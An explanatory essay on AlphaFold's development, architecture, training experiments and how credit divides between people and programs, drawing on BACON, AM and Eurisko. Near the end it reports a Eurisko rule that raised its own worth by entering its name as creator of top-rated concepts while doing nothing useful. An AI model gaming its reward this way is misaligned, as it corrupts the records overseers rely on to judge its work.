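Entrants improved their predictions slowly. In the early rounds, unless they had a similar known structure to use as a template, they could usually produce a reliable detailed structure only for the smallest proteins. Sosnick writes that by 2014 results had largely levelled off, after accounting for the growth of the archive. But in that year's round, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used matching mutations to predict a structure accurately without a template. This approach and other improvements brought a noticeable gain in 2016.

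DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. Its original AlphaFold ranked first on proteins that had no similar known structure to use as a template. In that round, entrants predicted the overall fold of most proteins correctly for the first time, but AlphaFold's predictions were still not accurate enough to replace experiments.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* reports that AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets in 2020. A prediction would score about that if 75 per cent of its alpha-carbons were within 1 ångström, 95 per cent within 2 and all of them within 4. The next best group's typical backbone error was about three times as large as AlphaFold's. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult, who had watched the field for 26 years, called the result "just astonishing". Sosnick mentions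 an estimate that AlphaFold was five or six years ahead of existing methods. If that is about right, the field was already moving towards a solution without DeepMind, but much more slowly.

### CASP since 2020

Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows, and predictions sometimes help experimenters correct their mistakes. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that for every single-protein target in 2024, somebody had predicted the fold.

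For much of CASP's history, groups that adjusted their predictions by hand beat automatic servers, which take a sequence and return a structure without human help. In 2024 the best group on single proteins was a server. People had designed it, largely around AlphaFold, but they no longer needed to use their judgement on each protein.

Progress on other molecules has been mixed. For complexes of several proteins, Lensink and Brysbaer report high-quality predictions for about 40 per cent of targets in 2022, up from 8 per cent two years earlier, mainly because entrants had adopted AlphaFold's methods. Antibodies attached to the molecules they bind remained difficult to predict. In 2024 nearly all predictions for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was available, probably because the PDB has far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

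The organisers responded by making the test harder. CASP began as a neutral test for any method, and they now choose its problems partly by where AlphaFold fails. For the 2026 round they asked experimenters for antibody complexes, RNA, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. Their rule of thumb was that a structure AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably too easy. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) lists both Jumper and Baker on the scientific advisory board.

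Entrants presented their results in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of the structures they produce.

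This round came after a difficult year for CASP's finances. The competition had long relied on an NIH grant, which paid $638,990 in the 2023 financial year. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* gives 31 May 2025 as the end of the project period, well before the 2026 round. The organisers went ahead anyway, and CASP's website still lists NIGMS as its sponsor. The grant was small for what it supported, since a year of CASP cost about as much as determining six or seven structures.

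### Many goals and no single planner

The first people who set out to build AlphaFold were at DeepMind. Hassabis gave three reasons why protein structure suited AI: it was a massive search problem, the PDB had more than 100,000 examples to train on, and anyone could measure success by comparing a prediction with the known structure. Choosing a problem for these reasons is a clear case of consequentialist cognition, but the last two depended on work other people had already done.

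Those people also planned, in their own areas. A crystallographer who studies an HIV enzyme because she hopes it will lead to a drug is choosing by predicted outcomes, just like the traveller who goes to the airport. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* counts more than 60,000 structural biologists who have contributed to the archive, so the claim that AlphaFold depended on people who plan is true of thousands of people. The more interesting claim, that people steered the pipeline towards AlphaFold, is false for most of the pipeline's history.

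Structure prediction could be seen as a common aim from the 1960s onwards, and NIGMS came closest to being its single planner. It required its researchers to deposit their structures, paid for a survey of protein shapes and funded CASP. But NIGMS supports basic medical research in general, and the requirement and the survey would have been worthwhile even if prediction had never worked. CASP's founders wanted better predictions, but they left it to the entrants to find a method, and the winning method surprised them.

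Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors on science funding, argues that people could create such conditions on purpose. It attributes AlphaFold's success to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method: a precisely defined task, a public set of good data, an agreed measure of success and a ranking of competitors. It thinks other sciences invest too little in these things because they benefit a whole field more than whoever pays for them. A funder who followed this advice would plan for a system like AlphaFold from the start, which nobody did for proteins.

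The history also makes the replacement claim harder to apply, because an AI that took over "the human share" would be taking over several jobs that need different amounts of planning. Checking deposited structures for errors takes very little, choosing which protein to study takes more, and seeing in 2016 that the data and the test were ready for a neural network took more still. Soares's argument about persistence fits Perutz, who stayed with one molecule for 23 years. It fits the archive less well, because the archive outlasted its founder and grew for half a century as people pursuing their own aims added to it.

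## What did the designers build into AlphaFold, and what did training find?

DeepMind's engineers planned for a program like AlphaFold and built a lot of knowledge about proteins into its design, but they did not write down the rules by which a protein's sequence determines its shape. Nielsen notes that AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, the numerical settings of the network, and the engineers relied on training to find good values for them. This matters for the human-pipeline reply because people can't have planned in detail what they could only learn by studying the finished network.

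AlphaFold combines two older approaches, which Jumper and colleagues describe. Some researchers simulated the physical forces within a protein, but this takes too much computing even for proteins of moderate size. Others, including many CASP entrants, compared related sequences and known structures. AlphaFold's designers used physics and geometry to decide how information moves through the network, then trained it on measured structures and related sequences.

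### From a sequence to coordinates

For each new protein, AlphaFold 2 first uses ordinary search software to look through several databases for similar sequences. The software lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain. One of the databases groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. The software can also fetch up to four known structures of similar proteins as templates. The designers relied on biologists' existing knowledge that related proteins tend to share a shape and that positions that touch tend to mutate together.

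The network then works with two tables. The alignment table has a list of numbers for each position in each sequence, and the pair table has one for every pair of positions in the target protein. Hayduk (2026) points out in *The Annotated AlphaFold2* that the pair table at first records only which amino acids the two positions hold and how far apart they are along the chain, with all separations above 32 treated as the same. At this stage it contains no information about matching mutations.

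The main part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that update both tables in turn. Much of the updating uses attention, an operation in which each entry takes in a weighted mixture of other entries, with weights that the network calculates from their contents. To carry evolutionary information into the pair table, each block compares every two columns of the alignment. Leaving out some learned scaling, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *AlphaFold*, a set of lecture notes, give the step as

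z<sub>ij</sub> ← z<sub>ij</sub> + (1/N) Σ<sub>s</sub> m<sub>si</sub> ⊗ m<sub>sj</sub>

where z<sub>ij</sub> is the entry for positions i and j, m<sub>si</sub> is the entry for position i in sequence s, N is the number of sequences, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, the average of these products will reflect it. The pair table in turn affects how much attention each position in the alignment pays to the others.

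The designers also built in a fact about geometry. Any three amino acids form a triangle, so the distance from the first to the third cannot be greater than the other two distances added together. A table that ignored this could describe a shape that cannot exist. Each block therefore updates every pair with information from the other two sides of each triangle that the pair belongs to:

z<sub>ij</sub> ← z<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> ⊙ b<sub>jk</sub>

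Here a and b are adjusted copies of the pair table, k runs over all the other positions, and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. The formula does not force the distances to be consistent. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, writes that many researchers, including his own group, had tried to impose the triangle rule mathematically. DeepMind instead made it easy for information to pass between the three sides and left the network to learn how to use it. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed DeepMind's paper for the journal, considered this a good general way to put expert knowledge into a neural network.

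The structure module follows the Evoformer and produces the coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point and face the same way, and the module moves and turns each one over eight rounds. It uses invariant point attention, a geometric form of attention that gives the same result if the whole protein is rotated. The designers took the rigid triangles from chemistry, since the three backbone atoms have nearly the same arrangement in every amino acid. But they deliberately ignored the fact that amino acids form an unbroken chain. The module can break the chain while it works, so it can correct one region without moving the rest. A conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds at the end, though Jumper and colleagues found that these repairs do not make the structure more accurate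 on the usual measures.

The program then feeds its results back into the network and runs the whole calculation again, for four passes in total. DeepMind calls this recycling.

### Learning from measured and predicted structures

For each training example, the network predicted the structure of a piece of protein up to 256 amino acids long, a formula scored the errors, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce them. Training on about 10 million examples took around a week, followed by four days of fine-tuning on longer pieces. Finding parameters that also work for proteins outside the training set is harder than fitting one known structure, which Hayduk's small teaching version can do on a laptop in thirty seconds, to within about 2 ångströms.

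The designers gave the network extra tasks. They hid or changed random entries in the alignment, and the network had to restore them. To do this well, it had to learn how positions depend on each other, but nobody had to choose a statistical formula for that dependence. The network also had to estimate the accuracy of its prediction at each position.

They then used one trained network to help train another, a method called self-distillation. The first network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the team selected the high-confidence predictions. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB. To keep the new network from reproducing the old one's answers, they gave it shorter pieces of each protein and alignments with fewer sequences. Self-distillation considerably improved the network's accuracy.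 Experimenters had therefore measured only a quarter of the examples in the final training run, although the first network, which predicted the rest, could not have been trained without measured structures.

### The main loss

AlphaFold's main loss, the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), compares the predicted structure with the true one from the position of each amino acid in turn. Ahn and Kim explain that if training instead used the average error after laying one structure over the other, one badly placed section could dominate the result.

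A frame is a set of coordinate axes attached to an amino acid. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *FAFE*, define it by a rotation R<sub>i</sub>, which gives the directions of the axes, and a position t<sub>i</sub>, which gives their origin. An atom at x<sub>j</sub> has the local position

p<sub>ij</sub> = R<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>(x<sub>j</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>)

in frame i, where R<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> undoes the rotation. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the local position in the predicted structure and q<sub>ij</sub> the one in the true structure. The loss, which *AbGaze* (2026) writes out in full for a system that designs antibodies, is then

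FAPE = (1 / FP) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> min(d<sub>max</sub>, |p<sub>ij</sub> − q<sub>ij</sub>|)

F is the number of frames and P is the number of atoms, so the formula averages over every pair of frame and atom. The bars give the distance between the two local positions. That distance is capped at d<sub>max</sub>, usually 10 ångströms, so that a single very large error can't dominate the average.

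Suppose a protein has three amino acids, and we count only one atom in each. In the true structure, the atoms lie in a straight line at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0), in ångströms, and all three frames point along the line. The prediction gets the first two amino acids right but bends the chain upwards at the second, so the third atom is at (4, 4) and its frame points up.

In the first frame, the third atom should be at (8, 0) but is at (4, 4), so the error is √(4² + 4²), or 5.66. In the third frame, the first atom should be at (−8, 0). Its predicted local position is (−4, 4), because the frame has turned with the chain, and the error is again 5.66. The second atom is at (−4, 0) in both versions of the third frame, so it has no error there. All nine errors are:

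| Frame | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |

They add up to 16.97, and dividing by nine gives a FAPE of 1.89 ångströms. Now leave the three atoms where they are, but let the third frame point along the original line instead of up. The second atom is then wrong in that frame too, and the loss rises to 2.51. A prediction therefore has to get the orientation of each amino acid right as well as its position. In three dimensions the loss also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a list of distances between atoms cannot do. (The OpenFold code on Hugging Face also divides the result by 10 ångströms, which would turn 1.89 into 0.189.)

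The choice of loss affects what the network can learn. Wu and colleagues showed that when one protein in a complex is rotated more than 90 degrees from its correct orientation, AlphaFold's FAPE loss gives a weaker training signal as the error grows. They fine-tuned AlphaFold with a loss that measures the angle directly, and the new version correctly predicted 52.3 per cent of their antibody-target test complexes, almost three times the original's rate. FAPE can also make training uneven when bond angles are wrong. According to *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025), this is partly why the designers added losses for bond angles and impossible structures.

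### What happens when parts are missing

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to see how much performance falls. Jumper and colleagues did this by re-running AlphaFold on the proteins from the 2020 CASP test with fewer sequence databases. Leaving out the largest database lowered the average score by 0.4 points on the 100-point GDT scale, and leaving out MGnify, a collection of sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, so each could mostly make up for the loss of the other. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences in its alignment, and having more than 100 adds little.

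The parts of the network overlap in a similar way. Two different operations pass information round the triangles, and the network is highly accurate with either one, though better with both. AlQuraishi was most surprised that accuracy hardly changed without invariant point attention, the part that dealt most directly with three-dimensional space. Researchers had speculated about it for months. Removing recycling also did little harm, by his reading of the results, but removing the two together lowered accuracy considerably. He concluded that either could do the late refinement, and that invariant point attention did it with far less computation.

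Templates also mattered little, except for proteins with few or no known relatives. The task of restoring hidden entries helped most when the alignment had few sequences, though not when it had only one. The designers had supplied much more knowledge than the network needed for an average protein, but it needed more of that knowledge for unusual proteins.

### Training on a fraction of the archive

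DeepMind released the trained network but not the code for training it. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole system, trained it from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Their version reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, so the team could retrain it repeatedly on smaller sets of structures.

Ahdritz and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted and experimental structures. A network trained on all of the roughly 132,000 different protein chains peaked at 0.83 in the early phase of training. With 10,000 chains picked at random, it exceeded 0.81. With only 1,000, it reached 0.64, slightly more than the 0.62 that the original AlphaFold scored at CASP in 2018 after training on over 100,000. The researchers conclude that the new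 design made AlphaFold about 100 times more data-efficient. This figure is rough because the two systems were tested on different proteins, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

Nobody could simply have trained AlphaFold in 1999, even though the PDB already held 10,000 structures by then. A random sample of today's archive is probably more varied than the whole 1999 archive, and the retrained networks still used modern sequence databases.

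The team also made the training data unrepresentative. Biologists sort protein structures into classes, such as those made mostly of spirals (helices) or mostly of flat sheets, and into finer groups called topologies, which share an overall arrangement. In one set of experiments the team removed whole topologies, and in another they kept only one class. They then tested every network on the same recent structures:

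| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| All available topologies | 0.806 |
| Half of them | 0.786 |
| 10 per cent | 0.678 |
| 5 per cent | 0.567 |
| Mostly helices | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheets | 0.713 |

Variety mattered more than quantity. About 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies produced a worse network than 5,000 chains chosen at random. But even the networks with very lopsided training did not fail completely. The one trained mostly on helices gave the sheets in one test protein about the right overall shape, but placed the atoms too imprecisely for standard software to recognise them as sheets. (Its training set did contain a few sheets.)

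Ahdritz and colleagues think the network learns from local patterns rather than from the shapes of whole proteins. The order in which it learns fits this. It predicts short fragments accurately before it can assemble a whole protein, and it gets helices right first, then sheets, then the rarer elements. No one programmed this order, which roughly follows how common each element is.

They add, however, that the network mainly learns how to get from an alignment to a structure, and that an alignment already contains a good deal of structural information. Earlier methods had extracted some of that information without using any measured structures. So a small set of structures was enough partly because evolution and the people who sequenced the genes had supplied other evidence about the same shapes.

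### Did the network learn physics?

In some respects, AlphaFold's predictions look as though they follow physical laws. It places hydrogen bonds well, although the designers included no formula for scoring them. In 2022, Roney and Ovchinnikov used it to estimate the accuracy of existing protein models. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) summarises their finding that AlphaFold could learn a highly accurate energy function, a score that is lower for shapes that physical forces favour. Evolutionary information then helps it find a low-energy shape. Jumper and colleagues had similarly suggested that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

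Ahdritz and colleagues report that the networks they trained were, for a brief period, already fairly accurate but still lacked this energy function. So if AlphaFold does learn something like physics, it does so after it has learned most of what it needs to do well on the standard scores.

Proteins that switch between two folds provide a stricter test of whether the network learned physics. Both shapes come from the same sequence, so a network that had learned the physics should predict the second one without having seen it. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. But *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* compared a set of such proteins with the list of structures used to train OpenFold and found all of them there, so the network might simply have remembered the answers.

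To rule this out, Bryant and Noé retrained the AlphaFold 2 design on a version of the PDB with alternative shapes removed. The new network, CFold, predicted 57 per cent of the missing shapes correctly, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a January 2026 review. Most of the successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein swinging relative to another. Schafer and Porter (2025) tested CFold on fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*. The review reports that CFold systematically failed when the second fold was absent from the training data. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) adds that there was no sign that CFold used matching mutations to find these large changes.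 Networks with other designs have had similar trouble.

These failures are strong evidence against the idea that AlphaFold contains a general theory of folding, but they don't show that it only memorises. CFold could not have memorised the 57 per cent it predicted correctly, and a network that only stored known folds would have done much worse in the OpenFold experiments. AlphaFold was also trained to predict only the shape most likely to appear in the PDB, not every shape a protein can take. A learned score could be accurate near familiar arrangements and unreliable far from them, which would explain both sets of results.

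The network also seems to miss some physical detail within ordinary structures. In *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* (2023), researchers fine-tuned OpenFold with an additional loss taken from a standard model of the forces between atoms, and the predicted structures improved.

### Systems with less built in

Later designers removed some of the knowledge the AlphaFold 2 team had built in. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, has to handle DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions as well as proteins, and many of these have no amino acids to attach a frame to. DeepMind replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step. This version has no built-in rule that rotating a molecule leaves its shape unchanged, and no longer uses FAPE. It processes the alignment much more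 briefly but keeps the triangle operations.

Other groups removed the alignment. ESMFold, which King discusses, replaces it with a language model trained on protein sequences, and has predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins from environmental samples. ESMFold still builds on OpenFold's code. Apple's SimpleFold also works without alignments and has a simpler network than AlphaFold.

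Designers can therefore replace some expert knowledge with more learning. That knowledge was still useful in 2020, when it helped AlphaFold 2 learn much more from a limited number of structures. But several of the system's cleverest features helped produce the result without being necessary for it.

### Is refinement a kind of search?

The first AlphaFold searched for each protein's shape. As *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains, its network predicted the distances between amino acids and the angles of the backbone. The program turned these predictions into a score for possible shapes, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to improve the score. AlphaFold 2 is built around a fixed series of calculations instead of a search. Between passes, it does not compare the new structure with the old one to keep the better of the two.

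AlphaFold still does some searching outside the network. DeepMind trained five versions of the network, and for each protein the software keeps the prediction with the highest estimated accuracy. The physics program that repairs bonds also searches, by reducing an energy score. People designed both steps, and both choose among structures of one protein.

It is harder to tell what happens inside the network. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module to read out a shape after each of the 48 blocks, without changing the main network. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network had the final shape after the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the shape changed several times and settled only near the end. Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches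 and rearranges" parts of the protein.

AlQuraishi speculates about how this could work. In the geometric attention, each amino acid produces several points in space, and these affect which other amino acids it takes information from. The network could spread the points widely at first to locate a missing fragment, then place them more precisely in the next round. He says this would be a form of search.

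A simpler possibility is that AlphaFold improves a single structure step by step. One can find the square root of 2 this way, by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Each step improves the answer, yet the method never lists alternatives or chooses between them. AlphaFold's training encourages this kind of improvement, because the same network sometimes receives an almost complete structure, from a template or an earlier pass, and sometimes nearly nothing. The smooth progress that Jumper and colleagues saw for most of the calculation is consistent with this, while AlphaFold's behavior on ORF8 looks more like trying out alternatives. To settle the question, researchers would have to find competing candidates inside the network and a score used to choose between them. Nielsen said in 2023 that, as far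 as he knew, people had looked inside AlphaFold only casually.

Even if the network is searching, the candidates are only possible shapes for one molecule, and the network does not forecast what will happen after the program outputs one. In self-distillation, the first network's predictions did affect the second network, but training had rewarded the first only for matching known answers, never for its effect on the second.

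Other molecules influence AlphaFold's output in one way, through its training data. Experimenters often determine a protein's structure while another molecule is bound to it, and AlphaFold learned from those structures. It can correctly predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, even though its input doesn't include the haem. Its prediction leaves room for the haem because such proteins usually have that space in the archived structures.

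## How can credit be divided between people and a program?

AlphaFold's predictions drew on decades of other people's work, its designers' knowledge and what it learned in training. If people deserved nearly all the credit, the human-pipeline reply would seem much stronger. AI researchers had a very similar dispute over credit in the 1980s and early 1990s, when several programs appeared to make scientific discoveries and critics answered that the programmers had done the difficult part in advance.

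### Kepler's law from two columns of numbers

In 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published what we now call his third law. If you cube a planet's distance from the Sun and divide by the square of the time it takes to orbit, you get the same number for every planet. In the late 1970s Pat Langley began writing a series of programs called BACON, which could find laws of this kind in tables of data. He developed them with colleagues including Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist and one of the founders of AI.

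*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) gives BACON's three basic rules. If two quantities rise together, the program divides one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes a law that the quantity is always constant. BACON treats the quantities it has calculated exactly like measured ones, so it can apply the rules to its own results.

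Here is how the rules work on modern measurements of the six planets Kepler knew. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, relative to the Earth's, and P is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
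| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the program calculates D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant to within about a quarter of one per cent. The program has found Kepler's law in three steps. Each of its rules responds to a trend in a column of numbers, without using knowledge of planets or forecasting anything.

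Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that people had done much of the work by choosing the first two columns. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, so anyone who gives a program exactly these two quantities is relying on hindsight. They also rejected the possible defense that another program, a "representation module", could prepare the columns for BACON. They argued that working out how to see a situation can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

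### How BACON's makers replied

One of the answers from Simon's school was that they had never tried to reproduce the history of the discoveries. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, offered BACON as a model of how such discoveries might happen. *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI for scientific discovery, holds instead that the project aimed to explain how people had actually reached their laws. It examines Kepler's third law and the law of refraction, and argues that BACON used neither the data nor the methods of the original discoverers.

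Other replies more directly addressed the charge that people had given BACON the right variables. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the third version could identify and ignore irrelevant variables. People still had to supply the list of variables, but not every variable on it had to be relevant.

A later version could add a quantity of its own. Langley and Zytkow describe how it analysed the temperatures that result when two substances at different temperatures come into contact. The data identified the substances only by name, and the program could not do arithmetic with names, so it gave each substance a number based on how that substance behaved with water. At first this was circular, since the numbers fitted the results from which the program had derived them. But when mercury took the place of water, the same numbers fitted the new results. The numbers, 1.0 for water,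 0.456 for ethyl alcohol and about 0.033 for mercury, correspond to what physicists call specific heat, which nobody had put on the list of variables.

Simon and Yulin Qin also gave Kepler's problem to people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 subjects received the distances and periods with no hint that the numbers described planets. Four found the law, a fifth came very close, and their rules of thumb resembled BACON's. Most subjects failed, so the step BACON performed was not trivial. But the result also supports the critics' view, because if four of 14 people can find the law once somebody has prepared the columns, a large part of Kepler's achievement was probably knowing which columns to prepare.

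However, the human share of the work could shrink. Langley and Zytkow acknowledged that BACON was poor at finding where a law stops holding, so people had to work that out. Zytkow's program FAHRENHEIT automated this task. It moved away from the known data in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap between the last success and the first failure. This fixed routine was enough to do what a scientist might have called judging the limits of a theory.

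### What did Lenat put in?

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat met Stephen Wolfram, who later created the software Mathematica, and told him about a program that had discovered mathematical theorems. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that he was dismissive and asked, "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

Lenat had already run into this problem. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes his earlier attempt to build a program that could write other programs. As a test, it had to write a well-known program that learned to recognise arches made of toy blocks. Lenat imagined a group of experts writing the arch program together, wrote out their conversation, and turned each expert into a piece of software. The system produced the arch program perfectly but could do nothing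 else, because each piece contained only the facts needed for that conversation. Lenat had in effect written the answer himself, and he decided that a specific target made success too easy.

Lenat's next program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), therefore had no target. He gave it 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. One rule was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then found that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way. At first 62.5 per cent of its new concepts were good, but after about 200 discoveries the rate fell below 10 per cent, and AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

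In *EURISKO*, Lenat later explained why AM had worked. AM made small changes to short pieces of LISP code. John McCarthy, who invented the LISP programming language, had based it closely on mathematics, so a small change to a useful piece of mathematical code often produced another useful one. When Lenat tried to improve rules of thumb in the same way, he nearly always got worse rules. Some of the credit for AM therefore belonged to McCarthy, who had designed LISP for other purposes.

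Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques behind Lenat's program AM were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They used AM as an example of AI research that relied on large programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. This makes it very hard to assign credit, because outsiders can't tell how much of the result was already in the rules. The complaint applies much less to AlphaFold, since another team rebuilt it from scratch and matched its accuracy.

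### Sixty per cent Lenat

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules of thumb. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and each ship involved about 50 design choices, so nobody could test every combination.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game, along with a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the designs, simulated battles between fleets and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. According to Johnson, it reached its final design after some 10,000 battles. Its fleet had 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, whereas most human players fielded around twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each.

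Eurisko also found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat entered the fleet in the 1981 national tournament and won. The organisers changed the rules, but some of the program's more general lessons still applied, such as choosing nearly extreme designs. He won again in 1982.

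After each of Eurisko's nightly runs, Lenat deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning the tournament and Eurisko 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. He did not explain the figures, and they are hard to reconcile with that remark. If removing either one would have lost the tournament, then by that measure they contributed equally. He may have been thinking of the amount of work each did.

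Lenat's figures also don't show whether he or Eurisko was choosing by outcomes. Lenat certainly wanted to win, but Eurisko selected fleets because they won simulated battles. This fits Yudkowsky's description of a search very closely, with *x* as a fleet, *f* as the battle simulator and *S* high for a win. So the program that received the smaller share of the credit was doing consequentialist cognition, though only about a game.

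Eurisko kept its own records of credit, storing a number for each concept's worth and the name of its creator. During one run, Lenat noticed that a new rule's worth kept rising. The rule was searching for the most highly rated concepts and entering its own name as their creator, but it did nothing useful.

### Langley's five steps

Langley eventually stopped treating human help as a weakness. *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (Langley, 1998) identifies five steps at which developers or users can influence a discovery program, and recommends that they do so. It also describes what people contributed to each of seven new discoveries that scientists had made with the help of computers.

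People helped the earlier programs by putting the problem into a form a program could handle and choosing how to represent it, as Lenat did with his 146 concepts. They also prepared the data, adjusted the program, and sorted through its output. People did all of this for AlphaFold too, although they automated much of the sorting by having the software rank its own predictions according to estimated accuracy.

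A list like this is useful to anyone who wants to build such a system, but it doesn't show how much each step mattered. To find that out, we have to change one contribution and keep the others the same.

### The same groundwork with different methods

Part of AlphaFold's pipeline was available to every research group, including a clear problem, public archives and a blind test. CASP came close to an experiment that kept this shared groundwork the same and varied only the method. In 2020 AlphaFold's rivals predicted the same proteins and could draw on the same archives, so the groundwork cannot explain AlphaFold's large lead.

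The same test gave a very different result for BACON. All 14 of Simon and Qin's subjects had the prepared columns, and four could do the rest. The field's specialists in structure prediction also had the groundwork, which kept improving, but they worked on the remaining step for a quarter of a century without completing it. So even if the critics were right that BACON did the easy part, the same argument would not apply to AlphaFold.

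Comparing DeepMind with its rivals is an imperfect experiment because the groups differed in money, staff and computing power as well as in method. Computing power was probably not decisive, since a rebuilt version of AlphaFold reached most of its final accuracy with a small fraction of the training. A more basic problem is that people also designed the method, so the comparison measures what DeepMind added to the field's work rather than what a machine added to people's work.

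Comparing AlphaFold with an untrained copy would show what training added. The copy would have the same triangle operations and geometry but random parameters, so its predictions would be worthless. The knowledge of proteins that the designers built into the program was useless for prediction until training had set those parameters.

### The same method with different data

The retraining experiments kept the method but changed the data, and the network did nearly as well with only a small part of the archive. It would have had nothing to learn from, though, with no structures at all.

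The importance of the archive therefore depends on how much of it one imagines taking away. An archivist who says that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the Protein Data Bank and an engineer who says that it didn't need most of the structures can both be right.

CASP entrants have done poorly on RNA, which is scarce in the archive, and this seems to support the archivist. It is weaker evidence than the retraining experiments because RNA also differs chemically from proteins.

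Changing either the method or the data makes a large difference to accuracy. However, measuring the two effects and treating them as shares of the result leads to a problem with the arithmetic.

### Adding up the credit

Suppose we score each combination of groundwork and network for accuracy. These scores are invented and deliberately round:

| Combination | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Groundwork with older methods | 40 |
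| Network without data | 0 |
| Groundwork and network together | 90 |

Without the groundwork, the score falls from 90 to 0, so the groundwork seems to be worth 90 points. Without the network, it falls from 90 to 40, so the network seems to be worth 50. These add up to 140, but there are only 90 points to share. The extra 50 is the improvement from 40 to 90, which is counted twice because it needs both contributions.

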